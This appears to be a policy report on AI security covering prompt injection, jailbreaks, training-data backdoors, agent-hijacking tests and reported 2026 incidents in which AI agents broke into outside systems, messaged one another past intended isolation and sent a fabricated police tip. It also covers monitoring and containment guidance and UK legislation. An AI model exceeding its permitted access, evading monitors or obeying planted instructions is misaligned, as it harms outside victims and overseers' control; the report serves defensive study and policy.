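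Until new hardware exists, a company also has to choose between SL5 and serving ordinary customers. RAND did not think that a company could use the products available in 2024 to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for hardware that would let customers use a model without exposing the weights, and Gekker and colleagues were still asking for such hardware in 2026.

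Thiergart and colleagues avoid part of this conflict by designing their standard mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it, so an isolated network would cost it less. Theft would also harm it most, because a thief could use the model to build better ones. A head start of a few months might then grow instead of running out.

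The objection that security requirements favour large companies is harder to answer. Secure buildings and staff vetting cost much the same however many customers a company has. If they cost $500 million a year, that is 5% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but half the budget of one that spends $1 billion. Applying the requirement only to models above a capability threshold would exempt most small companies, but not one that builds an exceptionally capable model. That company could rent space in a secure data centre that several developers share, if somebody builds one and the large companies do not control who can use it.

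SL5 is hard to justify for cyber abilities that open models match within months, because the buildings alone take longer to finish than the developer's lead is likely to last. It is much easier to justify for a model that could speed up AI research, or one with a dangerous ability that no open model is close to matching. The case for SL3 does not depend on such forecasts, because any company whose model is worth hundreds of millions of dollars has reason to protect it from criminals and its own employees.

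## Protecting models from manipulation

An attacker who cannot copy a model's weights may still be able to control what the model does. Sometimes the attacker only needs to send the model a message (a jailbreak), leave text where the model will read it (prompt injection), or publish web pages that end up in its training data (data poisoning). None of these attacks requires breaking into the developer's computers, so securing the weights does little to prevent them.

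### How the attacks work

Prompt injection exploits the way a language model receives its input. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise their emails. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails into one input. If a stranger has written one of the emails to read like an instruction, the model cannot reliably distinguish it from the developer's or user's instructions.

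CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes agent hijacking as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system mixes trusted instructions with untrusted data. Programmers largely solved the problem for databases by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority over text it finds in an email, but the model learns this as a tendency and sometimes fails to follow it.

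The user may not notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a marketing email makes an agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who looks for a wording or pretext that the examples did not cover. Users can also get past filters. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a user and a capable model can converse in a language or code that a weaker filtering model does not understand.

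The most serious kind of jailbreak is a universal one, which works for a range of forbidden requests. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information. Someone planning an attack needs that consistency because the work takes many questions, and one harmful answer is of little use.

Attackers can poison a model before it is finished by planting documents in its training text. Developers gather much of that text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The planted documents link a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, to some unwanted behaviour. The finished model then has a backdoor, which ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal because they do not include the trigger.

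### Why a software patch does not carry over

A model's tendency to follow planted instructions comes from the same training that makes it follow its user's instructions. That training has shaped billions of weights, so there is no faulty line to rewrite, whereas engineers can usually fix a flaw in a web browser by correcting the code and sending the repair to every user.

A developer can train a model on examples of a known attack or add a filter that recognises it. Either measure often stops the attack and close variants, but nobody can list the other wordings that would still work.

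Fixing weaknesses in safeguards is still worthwhile. Davies, of AISI, said his team had found and reported attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and helped the companies fix the weaknesses involved. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the software industry's system for reporting vulnerabilities could work for AI safeguards.

Such repairs depend on the developer running the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot repair other people's copies.

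### Tests of agent hijacking

In January 2025 the US institute, later renamed CAISI, published a test of agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The test used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted such attacks.

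In each scenario, the agent received an ordinary task and came across data containing an attacker's instructions. The testers counted the agent as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the US and British institutes then developed new attacks using some of the workspace tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the red-teamers had not designed them for those.

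Both tests used the same model. A buyer who saw only the 11% result would have learned how well the model resisted old attacks, but almost nothing about how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it.

CAISI also found that average success rates can hide the most serious risks. It looked at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. One of the easier tasks was downloading and running a malicious program, which can give an attacker control of the user's computer.

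The security company Gray Swan then ran a public competition as a successor to this test, with help from both institutes and several AI developers. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful without its final answer revealing the attack. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

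These much lower rates can't be compared directly with the 81%, because they count every attempt, including beginners' failures, whereas the 81% is for the best attack after the red-teamers had finished developing it. The competition was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between ability and resistance, which could easily have been due to chance. Developers therefore cannot assume that improving their models' capabilities will solve the problem.

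Attacks also transfer between models. When the researchers reused attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks from Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who beats the best-defended model may therefore be able to beat its competitors with little extra effort.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* favours competitions because fixed tests become outdated as attackers learn. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition described in that paper. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week contest to hijack agent products already in use.

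### Chinese models, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from China's DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those using American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

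The evaluation also had a political purpose. The AI Action Plan had required CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This purpose justifies close scrutiny of the method, but the gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results for a newer Chinese model. For each malicious task, the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open models tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones. This result is tentative because it comes from a single malicious task.

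The jailbreak results depended on how the testers phrased their requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But when the request stated no malicious purpose, it never refused to develop working attacks on known flaws in browser software. A criminal who leaves out the motive may not need a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

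CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 from its published weights without adding filters, while the American models had the filters that ordinary customers get. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between running a model itself and using a commercial service, but it does not show which developer trained its model better. The Chinese companies' own services might have performed differently.

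### Poisoning with 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

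The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

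The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an attacker had needed to supply 0.1% of the text, as previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

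Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They planted a more dangerous backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

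The study does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Its largest model was small by frontier standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Defenders also have an advantage, since they can search the data and test the model after the attacker has planted the documents.

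The finding changes what developers should look for, because a filter that allows a tiny percentage of bad data could let through everything an attacker needs. AISI's list of red-team research, which runs to November 2026, includes no later poisoning experiment, so AISI's evidence on this point still comes from models far below the frontier.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. It said in its December 2025 Trends Report that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

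The time needed to bypass safeguards had increased, however. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and tried to get help with biological misuse from each. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known method worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. The UK government called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement", which is accurate for those two systems, but AISI found much less progress for some other systems and for requests outside biology. According to the summary of Davies's talk, biological misuse took five hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

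AISI also found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

Seven hours of expert work would deter a casual user but not a criminal group. Most of that work also falls on whoever finds the jailbreak first. If that person publishes it, others can copy it in minutes until the developer responds. Automation may reduce the effort further. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

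### What happens after 100 attempts

A low success rate offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of the results of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
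|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a developer cuts an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That matters if each attempt costs money or risks exposure, but much less if the attacker only has to send another email.

Real attempts are often not independent. In the January 2025 test, CAISI tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion. The average probably combined attacks that usually worked with others that almost never did and that repetition did not help.

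The competition shows the same effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 for each of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have been expected to succeed in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, although participants also spread their attempts unevenly, which may explain part of the gap.

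Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate an attacker's chances, because people learn from failed attempts and their hundredth may be much better than their first. Dziemian and colleagues saw successes against several models rise sharply, possibly because participants had found an effective method and begun reusing it. A defender can make later attempts less likely to succeed by suspending an account after a few suspicious requests, but suspension does little against someone who plants instructions on a web page and waits for agents to read them.

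Failures can also be correlated across customers. If 1,000 companies use agents built on the same model, an attack that works on one may work on hundreds of the others. The expected number of victims could be the same as if failures were independent, but the harm would come all at once.

### What a rule can require

Testing can put an upper limit on how often known attacks succeed. If an attack works 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A tester who sees 300 failures can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate for that kind of attack is below 1%. The result does not cover attacks invented later, so no regulator can certify a model as immune to manipulation. A law that demanded immunity would either keep every current model off the market or encourage companies to define "attack" narrowly enough to pass.

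A rule can instead require developers to test against people who adapt their attacks to the model, to allow repeated attempts, and to report results separately for the most harmful actions. The difference between 11% and 81% in the first hijacking test shows how much adapting the attacks matters. Testers also need the version that customers will use. Under the US institute's voluntary agreements, developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing these models helps find dangerous abilities, but it cannot show how well the full safeguards work.

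Since some attacks will succeed, a rule should also require developers to have a plan for receiving reports, blocking new attacks quickly, warning customers and testing the repair. In the GPT-5.5 case, AISI found the weakness but could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed it, which shows why repairs need to be tested.

Companies that use agents can limit the damage from manipulation by restricting what an agent can reach. If an agent can read emails but cannot send, delete or change anything, a hidden instruction may distort its summary but cannot make it forward the inbox to a stranger. The same limits help if an agent exceeds its instructions without any attacker. This approach is called the principle of least privilege, and it is one of the measures the US government listed in the Federal Register (2026) when it asked for advice on securing agents. NIST said the answers would inform voluntary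 guidelines, which do not by themselves oblige companies to act.

A response plan works less well for open models, because the developer cannot block attacks on copies that other people run. The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and criminals will prefer the old one. Most testing of open models therefore has to happen before release, and testers should assume that some users will remove the safeguards.

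## Containing AI agents that act outside their instructions

AI agents have broken into other people's computers without anyone telling them to, unlike hijacked agents, which follow hidden instructions that somebody wrote. In such cases the AI system is the source of the breach rather than its target, which stretches the usual meaning of "security". The events of summer 2026 did not fit the working definition of an AI incident that NIST shared with CISA, which as recently as May of that year covered AI as a "victim or target" (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*).

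### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and counted about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which took part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that they found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing.

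Isolating agents from one another matters because a large test gives them many chances to find a way out. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a gap, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will. With isolation, only the agent that finds the gap escapes, but if agents can exchange messages, one discovery may be enough for all of them to escape.

The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own agents, and it found comparable incidents. It blamed them mainly on the test software and operational failures, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A malicious software package from one of the tests ended up on the systems of a security company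 and on 14 others.

Some incidents took months to detect, disclose or confirm. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

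Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or tests, and about half of these reached an outside party. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar that the real number is over 80 by his own count. Neither number measures how often agents break their limits, because the companies' total number of tests is unknown.

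By its own figures, UK AISI carried out 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8% of the runs. This is a small sample from one institute over four days, and unsanctioned actions don't necessarily do damage. But the runs show that the problem also occurs outside companies racing to release a product.

These cases show that testing can be dangerous. To learn whether a model can break into a network, a tester has to give it tools, a target and plenty of time, and often removes its safeguards as well. If containment fails, the tester has launched the kind of attack the test was meant to predict. Governments that want more testing of frontier models therefore need better containment first, at both their own institutes and the companies.

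### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The guidance, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions compromise the rules (explicit or implicit) or controls the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

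"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The damage doesn't have to involve computers. The National Law Review lists other examples from the agencies, including moving machinery in unauthorised ways, making unauthorised payments and contacting outsiders without permission. The false tip to the Philadelphia police appears to be an example of the last.

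The definition is harder to apply when the instruction is vague. Suppose a company enters an agent in a hacking contest and tells it to win by any means. Contestants are supposed to find a file hidden on a practice server. The agent instead breaks into the organiser's computer and reads the answer there, which nobody has told it not to do.

On the plain wording of the definition, this is a control incident, because nobody directed the agent to break in. The company could argue that "at any cost" covered the break-in, but it only directed the agent to achieve a result. The lack of an explicit rule is no defence either, since implicit rules count and few organisers mean to offer their own computers as targets.

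A small change to the agent's instructions can change how an event is classified. If the company had told the agent to use any computer it could reach, the break-in would be hard to call uninstructed, although the organiser would suffer the same damage. Classifying events by their cause helps an operator work out what to repair, but it is much less useful to a victim, who needs to know what the agent took.

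The NSA (2026) used looser wording in its press release announcing the document, describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Under that wording, a company that did not care how its agent won would have had no incident. Because it refers to real-world impacts, the wording might also exclude an agent that broke its limits but never left a simulated network, which the joint definition could include.

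Operators will usually decide what their implicit rules were after something has gone wrong. A company that wants to report fewer control incidents can claim that it told the agent to do what it did, but if the agent broke into another organization's systems, the company would be admitting that it ordered the break-in. That should discourage false claims when there is an outside victim, but less so when there isn't one.

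Anthropic's misconfigured tests are also hard to classify. If a model was told to attack a target described to it as simulated, it arguably followed its instructions, and the people who connected the machines to the internet made the mistake. Training the model more strictly would not have corrected that mistake.

NIST plans to separate different kinds of incident in its general guidance too. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

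### The ten practices

The agencies' advice follows an incident from preparation to public disclosure.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation. | Give agents access only to what the task needs; hold drills; assess the risk before each series of runs |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Watch the model, its software, the computer and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
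| Respond | 5. Preserve evidence. 6. Stop the activity. | Keep the model's weights and records of its actions; pause similar agents; cancel stolen passwords |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Rebuild from clean copies; check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. | Warn outside victims; share timelines; publish details as early as feasible |

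Much of this is ordinary network security, but the agencies tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes. An agent should therefore reach the network only through a monitored gateway that permits a short list of destinations. This would have helped in Anthropic's case, because a gateway blocks access to the live internet whatever the model has been told. But someone still has to check that the gateway is in place, and the people who misunderstood the original arrangement could get this wrong too.

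Some of the advice has no close equivalent in older guidance. Operators should place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when touched, where no agent is supposed to go. They should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that monitors it. When investigators use AI to establish what happened, they should have people and models from a different family check its conclusions, since a model closely related to the one that failed may share its faults.

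Recovery is more complicated if the incident happened during training. Suppose developers penalise a model every time a monitor catches it leaving its test environment. The model may learn to stay inside or to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore ask developers to design a recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

The practices are voluntary. ExecutiveGov reports that they draw on NIST's existing framework for handling computer incidents and on the American institute's own experience of running secure tests. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but TechRadar's critic objects that none of the known outside victims was training or testing such agents when one reached it. He also points out that the monitoring advice doesn't cover the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts in other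 companies' systems. The owners of those systems keep their own logs, which the agent did not write and usually cannot change.

He has a point, although his company sells security services. Guidance for laboratories has to concentrate on laboratories, so somebody else must write guidance for the hospitals and ministries that agents might enter, or that run their own agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has begun to do this for organisations that use agents. After UK AISI reported on agents in August, the centre published advice for businesses and public bodies of all sizes, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. Turner describes it as interim advice that will lead to more formal guidance. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the centre recommends confining agents, recording what they do and having an emergency way to "pull the plug".

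### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government plans to put some duties into law through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates regulations that protect essential services such as energy, health, transport and drinking water. The government's *Summary of the Bill* says that twelve regulators enforce these regulations. The bill would extend the regulations to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Organisations it covers would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

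The bill was not originally about AI agents. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should record whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to the sector, even if someone had averted the damage. His amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), would have brought some near-misses into official reports months before the Hugging Face attack. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that parliamentarians complained in a debate on 14 July that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole". The government had kept the scope narrow on purpose. According to Westminster Brief, a minister explaining in a speech why the government had introduced the bill said that the existing regulations were precise because "we regulate only where we must".

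Three months after the July debate, the government changed its position. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised amendments to address "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near-misses, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The government put forward its amendment a week later. The amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, but the details will come in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

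The bill was not yet law at the end of November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Commentators describe the AI clause very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A foreign developer could come within the bill as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller, who writes about his experience at the company HelmGuard, thinks this power is too weak.

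Both descriptions may be accurate, since a power can cover many parties but apply only in limited circumstances. Until the secondary legislation exists, neither companies nor critics can know how ministers will use the power. In the Commons, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah pressed the minister to name one case that the clause would cover, and he replied that he might need to answer by letter.

### The case for compulsory reports, and the problem of scope

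The delays of 2026 are the best argument for compulsory reporting. A victim that learns of a break-in after 84 days has gone that long without knowing it should change its passwords or check its records. The developer has reasons to delay disclosure, which can scare off customers and invite lawsuits.

Near-misses provide another argument for mandatory reporting. Miller's company found that one of its own agents, 50 to 100 steps into a task, had tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. A safeguard stopped it and nobody was harmed, so the company would have no duty to report the attempt. If ten companies reported the same kind of attempt, a regulator could warn everybody before an eleventh company's safeguard failed. In October, Narayan promised to cover near-misses, but by Miller's account the bill left reporting them voluntary in late November.

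The American practices also call for companies to share near-misses with the government voluntarily. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this kind of ongoing information sharing from formally notifying an authority. Companies may speak more freely when they aren't filing a formal notice that could be used against them. But because sharing is voluntary, the government learns most from the companies that are already careful.

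The British 24-hour reporting limit starts only when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so for the false police tip it would have started on day 72. Neal Swaelens, head of the company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would therefore have to come with proper monitoring of what agents do. He added that much would depend on which organisations the law covered and how it defined an incident.

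If the definition is too wide, regulators will receive more reports than they can handle. At the rate UK AISI observed, a developer that carried out 10,000 runs a day would see at least one unsanctioned action in about 820 of them. Most of these actions might be trivial. Too narrow a definition would miss the attempt at Miller's company.

A duty to report only "uninstructed" actions also depends on information that nobody has in the first 24 hours. A simpler rule would require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, and leave until later the question of whether the agent malfunctioned, followed a hidden instruction or obeyed its operator.

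The bill's coverage is the other difficulty. It concentrates on essential services, so a hospital would probably report an agent that entered its network, but a developer whose agent escaped during a test would not have to report anything unless the law treated the developer as a supplier. Smith objects to the law reaching foreign companies in this way. She fears that more rules will delay British access to the best models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, compared with 11% in the EU. However, Britain had no general AI statute when those delays arose, and they do not show how much a duty to report break-ins would add.

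The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would go beyond reporting and give ministers "last-resort" powers in an AI emergency. A shutdown power could limit the damage from a long attack, but only once someone had detected it, and at Hugging Face the agents had exchanged messages for days before anyone did.

### Better security or binding rules

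People who want governments to concentrate on security can cite these events as support. Use-based rules would not have covered them, and the remedies are familiar security measures such as isolation, monitoring and limited access. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had already warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the British plans but argued against "heavy-handed regulation" that would harm the country's competitiveness.

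Others conclude that developers need binding rules. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that developers had not yet shown they would act responsibly without regulation. He wants Britain to consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns what governments should work on and the other concerns whether companies may decline. The incidents support a focus on security, or at least containment. They also support binding rules, mainly because outsiders bear some of the risk. Under the American practices, a developer starts a test once its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, which is reasonable if the developer's own computers are at stake. But Services Australia, the agency whose portal OpenAI's agent entered, had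 no say in OpenAI's decision, and neither did Hugging Face. The White House Accord leaves the same gap, since each company chooses its own auditor.

Most of the incidents happened before the ten practices appeared, so they do not prove that voluntary guidance fails. The companies may follow the practices, and they disclosed some 30 cases. But guidance cannot compel the company that takes the fewest precautions. A short law could require developers to have someone independent confirm that a test network is closed before a dangerous run starts, and to warn any outside victim within days. The law would leave technical methods to guidance, which agencies can revise more quickly.

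National law would also have only partly covered the Australian case, in which an American company's agent entered an Australian government portal. Neither the American practices nor the British bill would have obliged the company to tell Australia. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement under which developers are "quick to report incidents", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to seek this agreement, called the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The duty would bind companies only after countries wrote it into their own laws.

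## What national AI safety institutes do and what they research

Governments cannot write sensible rules for frontier models or agents unless somebody can measure what these systems do. At least ten countries have given that job to an AI safety institute or a similar body. These institutes are meant to give their governments technical knowledge of advanced AI that does not come from the companies selling it. They test models, research better measurements and safeguards, write guidance and contribute to standards, and advise ministers and officials. The balance among these tasks varies a lot between countries.

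### Institutes, regulators and other agencies

Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. An institute would measure this ability, tell the developer and warn the government. A regulator could order the developer to delay the release. A standards body would bring countries and companies together to agree on a common test for such abilities. A cybersecurity agency would help hospitals repair their software, and an intelligence service would try to find out whether a hostile state was already using the model.

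The American institute is part of NIST, a standards agency, and helps industry write voluntary standards. International standards come from larger bodies, such as the joint AI committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC, whose members include Germany, Egypt, Brazil, Canada and India. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI. It rates the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 agreement on AI safety, as fast and expert but low in legitimacy. A few institutes can work out a good test quickly, but countries that had no part in writing it may not accept it.

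The American institute also does some work resembling intelligence analysis. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it assesses adversaries' AI systems, looks for backdoors in them and follows the state of international competition. The institute can do much of this without spying, because it can download openly released models.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is best described as a regulator with an institute's expertise. It evaluates general-purpose models, as an institute would, but it also enforces the AI Act's rules on them, so a bad test result can lead to a fine. Developers have to answer its questions, but they have more reason to keep quiet about problems it has not asked about.

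Japan's institute is a borderline case because it says it does no research and development of its own. It concentrates on guidance and on coordinating the work of ministries and public agencies. It still counts as an institute under the definition because it gives the government technical advice about advanced AI, though it relies on other people's research.

### The British and American institutes compared

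The British and American governments created their institutes without legislation. British ministers announced theirs, and the Commerce Department set up the American one within NIST. Both governments could therefore act quickly in 2023 and change their institute's name and priorities in 2025 without a vote.

The British institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with a budget of £66 million per financial year as of June 2026, according to AISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its total government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million, and reports that the American institute was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. At the same exchange rate, the British institute's annual budget was about $88 million, nearly nine times the American figure. The gap between the two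 governments' efforts is smaller, because the NSA and other American agencies do related work with their own money.

The difference may have grown since. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million in October for testing, research and developing technical standards, but did not say over how many years. The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats.

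AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times reported that staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. Pay affects whom the institute can hire, and testers who know less than a model's developers may fail to draw out its abilities. Staff who expect to return to industry may also hesitate to offend a future employer. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

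The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre on cyberattacks, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on chemistry and biology, and the Home Office on crime. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so the institute's findings could reach the prime minister quickly.

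The American institute's partners include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. It also has research agreements with the company Scale AI and the non-profit OpenMined. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover research and tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under another agreement, it helps the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase.

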